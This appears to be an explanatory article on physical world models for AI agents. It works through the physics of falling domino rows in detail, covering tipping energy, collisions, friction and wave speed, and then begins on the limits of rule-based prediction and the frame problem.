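# Physical world models in agents: predicting what an action will cause

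## What is a physical world model, and what must it represent?

A physical world model is an agent's internal model for predicting how physical objects will move, based on their current state and the agent's actions. A robot with such a model can simulate a push before its arm makes it. *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026), an essay by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her company, World Labs, traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that minds reason by running "small-scale models" of reality. According to the Shanghai AI Laboratory's *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), the appeal is that a working model spares a creature from having to learn everything by slow trial and error.

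Suppose a robot arm is about to push the first in a row of dominoes with a glass at the far end. The last domino may knock the glass off the table, come to rest against it, or never fall because the dominoes stopped falling partway along the row. The result depends on the height and spacing of the dominoes, the weight of the glass, and how slippery the table is. A camera shows some of these quantities but reveals little about others. To predict the result, the robot needs values for the quantities that matter and a way to work out from them what will happen.

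### State, action and the transition function

An agent is anything that acts on its surroundings, whether a person, a robot or a piece of software. An action is what the agent does, such as moving a fingertip forward at five centimetres per second. The state describes how things are at one moment. World Labs uses the word for the complete description, including every object, position, velocity and property, and points out that no agent ever sees all of this. An agent gets only partial observations, such as the pixels of a camera image or the reading of a force sensor.

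The state inside a model is much smaller and contains only what the model keeps track of. *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026), a tutorial for roboticists, restricts it to what is relevant to the task. For the domino row, that means keeping the tilt of each domino and leaving out the dominoes' colour and the room's temperature.

The core of the model is a transition function, which takes the present state and an action and returns the state a moment later:

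s′ = F(s, a, θ)

Here s is the current state, a is the action, and s′ is the next state. The letter θ (theta) stands for properties that stay fixed during the events, such as the mass of each domino and the friction of the table. These could also be included in s, with a rule that they never change; Zhang and colleagues list masses and friction coefficients alongside positions and velocities. Keeping them separate is useful because an agent can estimate θ once and reuse it for the next push, whereas an estimate of s is out of date a fraction of a second later.

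F may be a set of equations, a program or a neural network. *Physical AI* (2026), the Shanghai laboratory's monograph on machines that act in the physical world, adds a term for disturbances to the equation. In the domino case, this would cover a draught or a tremor in the arm. With that term, the model predicts a range of possible next states rather than just one.

Each application of F predicts only a short time ahead. To predict as far as the glass, the agent feeds each predicted state back into F as the next starting point. Running the model forward this way under a chosen series of actions is called a rollout. At sixty steps per second, a row of dominoes that takes two seconds to fall needs 120 applications of F. The robot acts in only the first few steps. After that, the action is "do nothing" while the dominoes keep falling, so an error in an early state can carry through many later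 predictions. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) uses "trajectory" only for a sequence of events that really took place and "rollout" for one that a model produced, which is a useful distinction when the two disagree.

### Predicting and reacting

An agent can push dominoes well without any F. It may have learned by practice that a brisk flick works on a row like this one. Such a habit maps observations directly to actions without predicting what will happen. Many current robot controllers work this way. Zhang and colleagues describe a class of them that take in camera images and a spoken or written instruction and output motor commands. Habits are also fast. When an object starts to slip from a robot's grip, the robot should squeeze at once, and *Physical AI* gives this as a case where control may bypass the world model.

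If someone swaps the plastic dominoes for wooden ones, or moves the glass two centimetres closer, the practised flick stays the same, but an agent with F can change a number and run the rollout again. It can also keep F when the goal changes from toppling the glass to stopping just short of it. Oh's main argument for world models is that how the world works is separate from what the agent wants, and only the second has to change with each new task. Using F this way takes computation and a further component to choose the action, because F only predicts what an action would cause. The robot still has to propose several pushes, roll each one out, and pick the one whose predicted ending it prefers.

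In familiar situations, a good habit and a good prediction lead to the same push, so nobody can tell them apart by watching. A better test makes a small change to the scene that alters the outcome. *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of nearly identical pictures with opposite outcomes, so anything that gives the same answer for both is wrong about one of them. For example, one picture shows a box at a table edge a few millimetres short of its tipping point, and the other shows the same box a few millimetres past it.

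### What the model has to hold

The usual starting point is to treat objects as rigid bodies, which never change shape. No real object is perfectly rigid, but a domino comes close, and the assumption greatly reduces how much the model has to track. Seen from the side, a rigid body's full state of motion is given by six numbers, which are its two coordinates, its angle, and the rate at which each of these is changing. Twenty dominoes and a glass therefore take 126 numbers.

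Those numbers are of little use without the properties that govern how they change. Each quantity below is included because some predictions go wrong without it.

| Quantity | An everyday prediction that fails without it |
|---|---|
| Shape | Whether a sofa will go through a doorway |
| Position | Whether a cup near the edge of a table will stay there |
| Orientation | Whether a mug under a running tap will fill |
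| Velocity | Whether the ball in a photograph is on its way up or down |
| Mass | How far a shove will send a suitcase that may be full or empty |
| Distribution of mass | Whether a bookcase with the heavy books on top will survive a bump |
| Gravity | Which way a plate goes when a hand lets go of it |
| Restitution | Whether a ball that hits the floor comes back up |
| Friction | Whether a walker on an icy path can stop in time |
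| Contacts | Which cups come along when someone lifts a tray |

Mass is the amount of matter in a body, and it determines how strongly the body resists a change of speed. A small difference in mass can change the outcome of an action. *DominoBench* (Ferrara, 2026), a set of picture puzzles about chain reactions, gives every object a mass equal to its density times its area, with stone at 2.5 per unit of area and wood at 0.6. In one pair of puzzles, a ball at the end of a domino row drops into a bucket on one arm of a seesaw, with a stone counterweight on the other arm. The ball tips the seesaw when the counterweight is 1.25 grid squares wide but not when it is 1.50 squares wide, even though everything up to that point happens the same way in both puzzles.

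A body's motion depends on where its mass sits, so a model stores more than the total mass. It also stores the centre of mass, which is the body's balance point, and the rotational inertia, which measures how hard it is to start or stop the body turning. For example, a domino with lead in its base has to lean further before it falls over than one of the same size and weight with lead in its top.

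Gravity gives a body of mass m a weight of mg, where g is about 9.81 metres per second squared on Earth, so a ten-gram domino presses on the table with a force of about 0.1 newtons. On the Moon, where g is about 1.6, the domino would be just as hard to accelerate but would press on the table with about a sixth of the force. The model therefore stores mass and g separately. In Box2D's *Simulation*, the manual of a widely used program that computes the motion of rigid bodies in two dimensions, gravity is a single setting for the whole world, and mass belongs to each body.

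Two further numbers describe what happens where surfaces meet. Restitution says how bouncy a collision is. It is the ratio of two speeds along the line of impact:

e = (speed at which the bodies separate) / (speed at which they closed)

The coefficient of restitution, e, ranges from 0, where two colliding bodies do not bounce apart, to 1, where they separate as fast as they met. A ball dropped from one metre hits the floor at 4.4 metres per second. With e = 0.8, it leaves at 3.5 metres per second and rises to 64 centimetres. Real balls bounce because they squash and spring back. A rigid body by definition cannot do this, so a rigid-body model uses e to represent the effect of the squashing.

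Friction resists sliding. Coulomb's rule, the standard approximation, sets a ceiling on it:

sideways force ≤ μN

N is the force that presses the surfaces together and μ (mu) is the friction coefficient. Friction supplies whatever sideways force is needed to keep the surfaces from slipping, up to the ceiling of μN; beyond that, they slide. *Further Applications of Newton's Laws*, a chapter of an online physics textbook, gives μ as 0.9 for shoes on wood and 0.1 for shoes on ice. A 70-kilogram person presses on level ground with 687 newtons, so friction can reach 618 newtons on wood but only 69 on ice. Once sliding begins, the coefficient drops to 0.7 on wood and 0.05 on ice. According to the textbook, these values are given to only one or two digits because the rule is approximate.

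Friction and restitution both depend on the pair of surfaces in contact, but models often simplify this. Box2D stores one friction value and one restitution value for each shape and combines them on contact. For friction, it takes the square root of the product of the two values. For restitution, it takes the larger value, which lets a super ball bounce on a dead floor but also makes it bounce as well off a mattress as off marble. Box2D also uses the same friction value whether surfaces are resting or sliding, while textbooks use a separate value for each. These simplifications are acceptable in a game. They may also be acceptable for a robot that must avoid damaging the glass, depending on its margin for error.

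The table's last entry, contacts, is needed because an agent may not know shapes and positions precisely enough to work out which bodies touch. Forces pass only between bodies in contact, and a gap of a tenth of a millimetre is enough to stop them. An agent that knows positions only to the nearest millimetre cannot tell from them whether the last domino leans on the glass or stands just clear of it. A touch sensor might detect the contact directly.

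### Explicit, learned and verbal prediction

Agents can get their predictions from three kinds of source. An explicit model is a world model that represents objects, properties and laws as numbers and equations that a person can read and change. A learned model is a world model that predicts with a neural network trained on data, such as recordings of moving objects. A language model's verbal prediction is text it generates about what will happen, based on a description or picture of the scene.

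With the explicit model, predicting what the row of dominoes would do on the Moon requires changing only one number, the strength of gravity. A learned model can capture effects that nobody wrote an equation for, but it may have no stored value for gravity and no obvious way to change it. *Physical AI* also describes hybrids, in which known physics provides most of the prediction and a learned part corrects what the equations miss. Verbal prediction is the easiest kind to ask for and the hardest to trust on its face. A sentence such as "the dominoes fall one after another and the last one tips the glass" describes what rows of dominoes usually do, and it reads the same whether or not the model calculated anything. Ferrara, who tested 30 models that take images and answer in text, concludes that a fluent account of a scene is no evidence of a correct prediction.

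The word "explicit" can mislead readers of other work on the subject. Oh calls a model explicit if it has a transition function that one can roll out, even when that function is a neural network. Much of what Oh calls explicit is therefore learned in the sense above.

### Other things called world models

World Labs calls "world model" one of the "most overloaded terms in AI today", noting that people apply it both to a video generator that makes beautiful but impossible flames and to a physics program that simulates combustion faithfully. Its essay sorts these systems by their outputs. For the domino row, a renderer would produce a film of the dominoes falling, a simulator their angles and speeds, and a planner the push. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* finds this scheme helpful but objects that it classifies only outputs. A single internal model might supply all three, and the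 scheme doesn't specify what that model should be like inside.

The older sense suits the robot and the glass. In *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook on agents that learn from trial and error, Sutton and Barto define a model as anything an agent can use to predict how its environment will respond to its actions. Yann LeCun, who left Meta to found a company that builds world models, still defines the term almost the same way. He also thinks it is "quickly becoming a buzzword", according to ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026).

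*How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) separates this narrow definition, in which predictions depend on the action and help the agent choose, from a broad one that includes any system that generates future states of the world. The paper accepts both as legitimate but objects that researchers gather evidence under the broad definition and then discuss it as if it showed that a system meets the narrow one. A video generator can produce a lifelike video of a falling row but produce the same video when the glass is twice as heavy.

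## What decides whether a row of dominoes falls, and how fast?

A row of dominoes keeps falling as long as each domino gets enough energy from the ones behind it to pass its tipping point. The speed of this wave depends mainly on the height of the dominoes, the gaps between them and the strength of gravity. Friction and bounciness change the speed somewhat, and in some rows they determine whether the wave reaches the end.

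One row will serve as the example throughout. Its dominoes are h = 48 mm tall and d = 7.5 mm thick, with a gap of s = 20 mm between each domino and the next. Their feet stay put on the table until friction with the table comes up below. (Here s means a gap and θ an angle of tilt. In the transition function the same letters stood for the state and the fixed properties.)

### Tipping one domino

When a finger pushes a domino near the top, the domino turns about its bottom front edge. At first gravity pulls it back. Once its centre of mass has passed over that edge, gravity pulls it forward. The centre of mass starts h/2 above the table and d/2 behind the edge, so it stands directly over the edge at

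balance angle = arctan(d/h) = arctan(7.5/48) ≈ 8.9°

Tipping the domino to its balance angle takes energy because its centre of mass has to rise from 24 mm above the table to half the domino's diagonal, ½√(h² + d²), or 24.29 mm. The push must supply 0.29 mm times mg, the domino's weight, which is about 29 microjoules for a ten-gram domino. Energies below are also given as heights in millimetres, and multiplying by mg converts them to joules.

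This energy hill is close to d²/4h, so a domino twice as thick needs about four times the energy to tip.

Past the balance angle the domino falls freely until its top front corner meets the next domino. That corner is a distance h from the edge on which the domino turns, so it has moved forward by h sin θ, and it touches when this equals the gap:

contact angle = arcsin(s/h) = arcsin(20/48) ≈ 24.6°

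By then the centre of mass has dropped to 23.38 mm, which is 0.91 mm below its highest point. If the domino started from rest at the balance angle, all the potential energy lost in that drop has become rotational energy. A domino turning about its bottom edge has rotational inertia I = m(h² + d²)/3, and setting ½Iω² equal to mg × 0.91 mm gives an angular speed ω of 4.8 radians per second. The corner therefore hits the next domino at about 23 centimetres per second.

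### One blow

Suppose the second domino has the same size as the first but is k times as heavy, perhaps because someone cut it from a denser material. The corner of the first domino strikes the flat back of the second, 43.6 mm above the table. Without friction between them, the force of the blow is horizontal. It acts at the same height above both bottom edges, so it has the same leverage on both dominoes, and the angular momentum that one loses about its own edge equals what the other gains about its own:

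I(ω₁ − ω₁′) = kIω₂

Here ω₁ and ω₁′ are the first domino's angular speeds before and after the blow, and ω₂ is the second's speed after it. The definition of restitution supplies the other equation:

ω₂ − ω₁′ = eω₁

Eliminating ω₁′ leaves

ω₂ = ω₁(1 + e)/(1 + k)

To fall from this blow alone, the second domino needs enough speed to raise its centre of mass the 0.29 mm needed to tip over. A heavier domino needs more energy to tip, but it also carries proportionally more energy at a given speed, so the required speed doesn't depend on its weight. The first domino arrived with enough energy to raise its own centre of mass 0.91 mm. Energy is proportional to the square of speed, so the second must leave at no less than √(0.29/0.91), or about 0.57, of the first's speed.

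| Restitution e | Speed of an equally heavy second domino, as a share of the first's | Heaviest second domino that the blow topples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.77 times the first |
| 0.13 | 0.57 | 1.00 times |
| 0.25 | 0.63 | 1.21 times |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.65 times |
| 0.75 | 0.88 | 2.10 times |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.54 times |

Equal dominoes need a coefficient of restitution, e, above about 0.13. Ordinary materials are well above this. In *Toppling dynamics of regularly spaced dominoes in an array*, Shi, Liu and colleagues used values of 0.85 for plastic dominoes, 0.62 for a resin laminate and 0.55 for perspex when they compared their model with published experiments. If the second domino receives only the blow from the first and e = 0.5, it falls when it is 1.6 times as heavy as the first, but rocks forward and drops back when it is 1.7 times as heavy.

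### Why a row can fall without any bounce

Rows of dominoes that don't bounce at all (e = 0) can still fall, because the first domino keeps pushing the second after hitting it. The first domino has passed its balance angle, so gravity is still pulling it down and it leans on the second. The table leaves out this push. According to the table, a row of equal dominoes with e = 0 should stop at once, because the second domino starts with half the first's speed and so a quarter of its energy, which is 0.23 mm when it needs 0.29 mm to fall.

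The two dominoes can then move as a pair, with a single combined potential energy. At the moment of contact, each further degree of tilt lowers the first domino's centre of mass by 0.115 mm and raises the second's by only 0.065 mm, so the combined energy falls from the start. The first domino's weight would have tipped the second even if the impact had given the second no speed.

The push matters more than the blow for heavy dominoes too. With e = 0, the blow alone can topple a second domino weighing up to 0.77 times as much as the first. The push that follows raises the limit to about 3.5 times. The limits in the table are therefore conservative. A domino within them falls, and one outside them may still fall if the first domino catches up and leans on it.

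Leaning isn't always enough to bring the row down. With the gap cut to 10 mm, the first domino makes contact at 12.0°, only about three degrees past its balance point. It has dropped by less than 0.04 mm, and its weight barely presses forward. To go over together, the pair would first have to rise by about 0.06 mm, which takes more energy than is available. So whatever the value of e, the first domino comes to rest against the second and the row stands. Flicking the first domino firmly, rather than releasing it from its balance point, could bring the same row down. An agent that knows only how dominoes usually behave would probably miss this, since the closer row looks, if anything, more likely to fall.

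### Van Leeuwen's leaning train

In a long row, many dominoes push at once. The physicist D. E. Shaw noted in 1978 that the fallen dominoes lean on each other and move together. J. M. J. van Leeuwen worked out the forces between them in *The Domino Effect* (2004) and later extended the theory to rows of successively larger dominoes. *Domino Magnification* (van Leeuwen, 2013) sets out the model's three simplifying assumptions: the dominoes never slide along the table, they stay in contact once they touch (which amounts to e = 0), and they slide over each other without friction.

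Under these assumptions, the tilt of the leading domino fixes the tilt of every domino behind it. Let θ₀ be the tilt of the leader and θ₁ that of the domino leaning on its back. The corner of the second has to lie on the back face of the first, and this requires

sin(θ₁ − θ₀) = [(s + d) cos θ₀ − d]/h

When the leader is upright, θ₀ is zero and the formula gives sin θ₁ = s/h, the contact angle found above. Substituting θ₁ for θ₀ gives the tilt of the next domino back, and repeating this step gives the tilts of the rest of the train. The model needs only the leader's tilt, its rate of turning and the number of dominoes that have fallen, instead of six numbers for every domino.

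The table shows the example train at the moment it hits the next standing domino, which then becomes the leader. The last column shows how fast each domino turns just after the impact, relative to the new leader's speed.

| Domino | Tilt | Relative turning rate |
|---|---|---|
| New leader | 0° | 1 |
| 1 behind | 24.6° | 1 |
| 2 behind | 46.0° | 0.74 |
| 3 behind | 60.0° | 0.43 |
| 4 behind | 67.5° | 0.21 |
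| 5 behind | 71.1° | 0.10 |
| Far behind | 74.2° | 0 |

The fallen dominoes come to rest at a tilt of 74.2°, each leaning on the next. The cosine of this angle is d/(s + d).

A blow at the front sends a jolt back through the whole train, because every domino has to stay in contact with its neighbours. Van Leeuwen's collision law takes account of this with a single number, J, the sum of the squares of the turning rates in the last column. It measures the rotational inertia of the whole train as felt at the front, in units of one domino. In the example J is 2.79. One unit belongs to the newly struck domino and the other 1.79 to the train that hit it. The law is

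leader's speed after the blow = [(J − 1)/J] × leader's speed before it

The new leader therefore starts at 64 per cent of the old one's speed. With only two dominoes, J would be 2 and the new leader would start at half the old one's speed, which matches the single-blow formula at e = 0. The train hits harder than a lone domino because the dominoes behind the front one add their mass to the collision.

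Each blow also destroys energy. The train keeps 64 per cent of its energy of motion and loses the remaining 36 per cent. Between blows, gravity makes up the loss. While the front advances by one domino, every domino in the train takes over the tilt of the one ahead of it, so the net effect is as if a single domino had gone from upright to its final lean. Van Leeuwen calls the energy this releases P, the "fuel" of the domino effect:

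P = ½mg(h − h cos θ − d sin θ)

with θ the final tilt. (The paper writes P as a fraction of ½mgh.) In the example the centre of mass drops from 24 mm to 10.2 mm, so P is 13.8 mm. That is about 47 times the energy needed to tip one domino.

### The steady speed

If K is the train's energy of motion just before a blow, its energy just before the next is

K(next) = 0.64K + 13.8 mm

When K is small, gravity adds more than the blow takes away, so the wave speeds up. When K is large, the blow takes away more than gravity adds, and the wave slows down. The two effects balance when K is about 39 mm, and every cycle after that is the same. In this steady wave, the leading domino turns at 15 radians per second just after it is hit and at 23 radians per second when it reaches the next domino. A lone domino falling from its balance point reached only 4.8 radians per second. Each domino leads for about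 23 milliseconds, and in that time the front moves 27.5 mm, which is the gap between dominoes plus the thickness of one. The wave therefore travels at roughly 1.2 metres per second.

For a row of any size the speed has the form

v = √(gh) × G(s/h, d/h)

G depends only on the proportions of the row. In the example, √(gh) is 0.69 metres per second and G is about 1.7. Making the dominoes four times as tall and thick, with gaps four times as wide, doubles the speed. On the Moon, the same row would fall at about 40 per cent of its speed on Earth. But once the first domino has reached its balance angle, the strength of gravity doesn't affect whether the row falls, because the energy released and the energy needed are both proportional to g.

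Larham (2013), in *Demonic Dominoes*, measured the speed by recording the clicks of the collisions with a laptop microphone and multiplying their frequency by the spacing. His dominoes were 51.6 mm tall and 7.9 mm thick, nearly the same shape as those in the example. At a gap of 0.43 times the height, close to the example's 0.42, the speed was 1.47√(gh). For the 48 mm dominoes, this is 1.0 metres per second, a sixth less than the frictionless model gives. Some shortfall is expected because real dominoes rub against each other. Over gaps from 0.23 to 0.72 of the height, Larham's speeds stayed between 1.33 and 1.53 times √(gh), so the gap only weakly affects how fast an ordinary row falls.

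He also stood the dominoes on their long edges, which halved their height and doubled their thickness relative to it. Those rows reached speeds of only about 1.15 to 1.19 times √(gh) at comparable gaps. A formula that uses height and gap but omits thickness will get their speed wrong.

### What drops out of the calculation

Mass doesn't appear in the speed formula. The energy released, the energy needed to tip and the rotational inertia are all proportional to mass, so it cancels in a row of identical dominoes. Shi and colleagues relied on this and set the mass to 1 in all their simulations. A row of heavy dominoes takes more energy to start and would hit the glass at its end harder, but it would fall at the same speed as a light row with the same friction and restitution.

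This holds only while all the dominoes weigh the same, because a collision depends on the mass ratio k between neighbours. In *Toppling dynamics of a mass-varying domino system*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2019) studied rows in which the mass changes by a constant factor from one domino to the next. Depending on the conditions, the toppling wave can travel at a steady speed, accelerate or stop. A robot looking at a row therefore needs to know whether the dominoes have the same mass, but it doesn't need to know what that mass is until it has to predict what happens when the row hits the glass.

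The gap can't drop out, because P depends on it. Dominoes that stand close together have little room to fall and end up leaning only slightly. A domino's centre of mass rises until the balance angle and sinks afterwards, and at twice the balance angle it is back at its original height. If the final lean is less than that, 17.8° here, P is negative and every fallen domino has cost the train energy. Setting P to zero gives the smallest gap at which the wave can sustain itself:

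s = 2d³/(h² − d²) ≈ 0.38 mm

In a tighter row, the wave dies out after some number of dominoes, even if the first push is violent. But in the row with 10 mm gaps, P is well above zero, so a wave can run indefinitely if it gets a stronger start than a domino released at its balance point.

### Why the first push stops mattering

The energy equation also implies that the train approaches the energy of the steady wave however hard the first domino is flicked, provided that the flick starts the wave at all. If the train begins with more energy than the steady wave, each collision leaves 64 per cent of the excess, so about 1 per cent remains after ten collisions. A shortfall shrinks at the same rate. The first few dominoes don't follow this arithmetic exactly, because the train behind them is still short, but the outcome is the same.

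Experiments also indicate that the starting push doesn't affect the wave's eventual speed. Shi and colleagues compared their simulations with two published runs, one with a fast start and one with a slow start. To match them, they gave the first domino starting speeds that differed by a factor of 3.6, and both waves settled at the same speed. In other runs, the speed settled after the front had passed about six dominoes, but it kept wavering around a constant value. They traced the wavering to irregular repeated impacts between neighbours, which a model with permanent contact leaves out. A simulation in *Rigid Clumps in the MercuryDPM Particle Dynamics Code* (2023) used a small ball to strike the first domino. The ball's speed strongly affected the wave at the beginning but not its eventual speed.

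A robot might need to knock the last domino gently against a glass. With twenty dominoes in between, a softer push at the start won't soften the final knock. The robot would have to change the row, for instance its last gap. The push doesn't need to be precise, because an error in the starting speed fades from one collision to the next, while an error in a gap or a friction coefficient acts at every collision.

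### Models with elastic collisions

Van Leeuwen's dominoes don't bounce at all, while other models assume that collisions lose no energy. In one such model, Efthimiou and Johnson (2013, first released in 2007) replaced each domino with a weightless rod carrying a point mass at its top. Each rod hits only its neighbour, rebounds, and takes no further part. The rods have no thickness, so they have no energy barrier to overcome before they fall.

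Working through the collision, Efthimiou and Johnson found that a struck rod starts with slightly less speed than the striking rod had. The ratio is

f = 2/(cos² β + 1/cos² β)

where β is the contact angle. The fall to the next rod then adds speed. Because f is less than 1, the effect of the first push shrinks at each collision and the wave approaches a limiting speed here as well, without any loss of energy. It takes far longer to get there. At the example's gap, f² is 0.96, so the first push fades to 1 per cent only after some 130 rods.

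The model's limiting speed fits real dominoes poorly. At a gap of 0.43 times the height, the model gives about 2.1√(gh), while Larham (2008) measured 1.47√(gh). For small gaps, the predicted speed grows as √(gh) divided by s/h, so it becomes infinite as the gap shrinks to zero. At a gap of 0.14 times the height, it is about 7√(gh), more than five times the measured 1.33√(gh). In *Validation of a Model of the Domino Effect?*, Larham found that the model matched measurements only over a narrow range of gaps, and that models in which many dominoes push together did better. He also complained that Efthimiou and Johnson had published no comparison with experiment, even though the data were easy to get.

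Researchers disagree about whether a wave of perfectly elastic dominoes would have a limiting speed. Under the single-blow formula above with e = 1, a domino that hits an equal one stops and passes on all its speed. Each domino then adds the energy of its own fall to what it received, so the wave accelerates without end. *The Domino Effect* reaches the same conclusion. Efthimiou and Johnson get a different answer because they assume that the blow conserves angular momentum about the foot of the second rod. Van Leeuwen rejects that kind of assumption because the two dominoes turn about different axes. His argument seems stronger for rigid dominoes without friction between them, since the table can also push up on the foot of the first domino during the blow, and that push exerts a torque about the foot of the second.

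In *How Fast are Elastic Domino Waves?*, Ding, Lau and colleagues (2022) nonetheless defend the elastic model as consistent, and they fix its worst fault by including the time a collision takes. Collisions take time because real materials deform slightly on impact. With this change, the predicted speed stays finite even at tiny gaps and cannot exceed the speed of a compression wave through touching dominoes. Their simulations, which built each domino out of small beads, followed the predicted trend.

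They also found that the elastic wave isn't seen on a table because real collisions lose energy. In the ideal case, a domino that has hit its neighbour bounces back to exactly upright and stops there. If the collision loses even a little energy, the domino doesn't quite get back to upright, so it falls forward again, hits its neighbour a second time and starts another wave, in which the dominoes push together. This second wave is faster and eventually overtakes the first. With friction as the only loss, such repeated collisions appeared only in chains of more than fifty dominoes.

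Ordinary dominoes lie between the two extremes. Simulations by Shi and colleagues, which let dominoes bounce, slip and separate, show clear rebounds in a row of plastic dominoes with gaps of about half their height. Leaning-train models that include friction agree well with these simulations when the gaps are small. At large gaps, the dominoes tend to separate after the first blow, so the models' assumption of permanent contact no longer holds.

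### Two kinds of friction

A domino rubs against its neighbour and against the table, and the two kinds of friction can have opposite effects. The engineer Destin Sandlin encountered these effects when he filmed falling dominoes with a high-speed camera for his YouTube channel. The wave moved slightly faster on felt than on slippery hardwood, and sometimes a row stopped. According to Physics World's *Friction plays crucial role in how dominoes topple in waves*, Sandlin gave up, saying he did not understand dominoes.

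His video prompted David Cantor of Polytechnique Montréal and Kajetan Wojtacki of the Polish Academy of Sciences to run 1,210 simulations of 200 dominoes each, independently varying the gap, the friction between dominoes and the friction with the table. *Friction Is Key in Domino Physics* (McCormick, 2022) reports that at a gap of half a domino's thickness, more friction between the dominoes slowed the wave, because rubbing takes energy out of it. More friction with the table sped the wave up, because it keeps a domino's foot from sliding backwards as its top falls forwards. A domino whose foot slides hits its neighbour lower down, where the blow is less effective at tipping it.

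For the dominoes in the example, half a thickness is a gap of less than 4 mm. At wider gaps, from 1.5 to 5 thicknesses according to Physics World, the table affected the speed much less. That range is 11 to 38 mm here, which includes the example's 20 mm. Cantor and Wojtacki think a domino with further to fall hits the next one harder, which makes the next one less likely to slide back, whatever it stands on.

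Above a coefficient of about 0.4, increasing the friction between the dominoes also hardly changed the speed, probably because the dominoes were already sliding over each other very little. Studies of sand piles have found that friction's effect on the steepness of the pile levels off at about the same value. An agent therefore needs a good estimate of friction only when the coefficient is below about 0.4.

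On a slippery table, a widely spaced row can still stop falling partway. Some waves stopped at gaps of more than three thicknesses (22.5 mm in the example) when friction between the dominoes was also high, because a domino could slide back so far that it toppled without reaching its neighbour. The surface has almost no effect on the wave's speed, so an agent that learned about friction by timing successful rows would have little evidence that a slippery surface can stop the wave. The example's gap is 2.7 thicknesses, just below the three-thickness threshold.

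Even without slipping, a domino can't reach a neighbour farther away than its own height, 48 mm. Beyond a gap of 0.87 times the height, about 42 mm, it hits the neighbour below the middle, which may push the neighbour's base away instead of tipping it over. Larham got one row to fall at about this gap, with his dominoes on their long edges, but it fell slowly and he distrusted the measurement.

Cantor and Wojtacki condensed their results into a formula that predicts the speed from the gap and the two friction coefficients, and it agrees closely with earlier experiments. Caishan Liu, one of Shi's co-authors, praised the work to McCormick but considers the problem far from solved. There is still no explanation of why the friction coefficients act as they do.

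### Rows of growing dominoes

A falling domino releases far more energy than it takes to tip it, so it can knock over a bigger neighbour. If each solid domino is r times as large as the last in every dimension, its mass is r³ times as large and its centre of mass is r times as high. The energy needed to tip it and the energy it releases are therefore both r⁴ times as large, or about five times for r = 1.5.

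Energy sets a rough upper limit on the size ratio r. The centre of mass of a domino from the example drops 13.8 mm as it falls to its final lean, while that of an equal neighbour must rise only 0.29 mm for it to tip. Since the energy needed to tip a domino grows as r⁴, the available energy would be too small beyond about r = 2.6. Collisions waste some of that energy, so the true limit is lower. Most of the toppling comes from the continued push of the dominoes behind, and the initial blow contributes little. At r = 1.5, the larger domino has 7.6 times the rotational inertia of the smaller, so a blow without bounce leaves it turning at only 12 per cent of the smaller one's speed before impact.

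Physics World's *How many dominoes will topple a cathedral tower?* reports that Van Leeuwen calculated a maximum r of about 2 when the gaps grow along with the dominoes. People had widely taken the limit to be 1.5. The best gap is about half the height of the larger domino. At wider gaps, the smaller domino is too short to reach. A real row is unlikely to get to 2, because near that limit the smaller domino strikes the larger one very low, which tends to make it slip. Van Leeuwen's model assumes that dominoes don't slip. To get close to the limit, he suggests using a high-friction floor and lubricating the dominoes' faces.

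In 1983 the physicist Lorne Whitehead described a demonstration of such a row. Futility Closet's *The Bigger They Are* (2022) reports that the first of its 13 dominoes was less than 10 mm high and that Whitehead tipped it with a piece of cotton, which took 0.024 microjoules. The last was 64 times as tall, so each domino was about 1.41 times as tall as the one before. It released 51 joules, about two billion times the energy used to tip the first. Growth in size accounts for a factor of 64⁴, or 17 million. The remaining factor of roughly 130 is the ratio of the energy one of these rather thin dominoes releases to the energy needed to tip it. Vanderbilt University's *Dominoes For Chain Reaction* describes a smaller set for lectures, with nine dominoes that grow by a factor of 1.5, in which the last releases 431,000 times as much energy as the first.

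The energy comes from whoever stood the dominoes up, and the first push only releases it. For an agent, this means that the size of an action can be a very poor guide to the size of its effect. In Whitehead's row, a touch of 0.024 microjoules brought down every domino, but after a slightly weaker touch the first domino would have rocked back and none would have fallen. In a row of growing dominoes, each takes √r times as long to fall as the one before it, or 22 per cent longer at r = 1.5, so the largest dominoes, which do the most damage, also leave the most time to get out of the way.

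## Why do systems that reason with rules find physical outcomes hard to predict?

Rules capture what dominoes usually do, but whether a particular domino falls can depend on small differences in several quantities at once. A rule in everyday terms has no place for those differences. The obvious rule for a row is that a falling domino knocks over the next one. In logical form, this is

Tilting(A) ∧ Upright(B) ∧ Next(A, B) → Tilting(B) a moment later

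Tilting, Upright and Next are predicates, which are statements about objects that can only be true or false. The sign ∧ means "and".

Once the first of the twenty dominoes in the example row is tilting, a program can apply the rule nineteen times to conclude that the last one will tilt. The program doesn't need the dominoes' heights, weights or speeds, and it would work just as well on a row of two thousand.

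Suppose that A is the first domino and B is a copy of it made of lead. A comes to rest leaning against B, although all three conditions of the rule hold. If the gap is wider than A is tall, A falls flat without touching B. If B stands at an angle to the row, A hits one side of it, and part of the impact turns B in place instead of tipping it.

### Adding exceptions

Adding conditions to the rule leads to exceptions that need their own exceptions. The rule could require that B not be heavy, that the gap not be wide, and that B not stand at too sharp an angle. But "heavy" has no fixed meaning here, because a domino that would stop the wave in second place may fall in tenth place, where a whole train of fallen dominoes pushes on it. Any exception for narrow gaps would also have to depend on the starting push, since the row with 10 mm gaps stands after a gentle start and can fall after a flick.

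A programmer could try to list the combinations of six quantities: the mass ratio, the gap, the restitution, the two kinds of friction and the strength of the first push. Three levels for each (low, medium and high) give 729 cases, and a single case can still include both falling and standing outcomes. A rule that instead used numbers for all six quantities in the inequality that determines the outcome would be a small physical model.

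Other exceptions involve no threshold. For example, someone might have glued B to the table or tied it to a shelf with thread, or a book might be lying against its far side. Each exception is easy to add once somebody has thought of it, but nobody can list them all. A physics engine has the same problem, because a simulation that doesn't include the glue also predicts that B will fall.

Researchers in logic-based AI ran into such troubles early, and they gave names to three of them.

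### The frame problem

When a robot pushes domino A, the glass at the end of the row keeps its colour and the table stays where it is. In classical logic, a program can conclude this only if someone has written formulas that imply it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the example of a red object that is painted blue and then moved to the garden. A program cannot conclude that the object in the garden is blue from the two rules "painting changes the colour" and "moving changes the position", because they leave open the possibility that moving the object changed its colour again.

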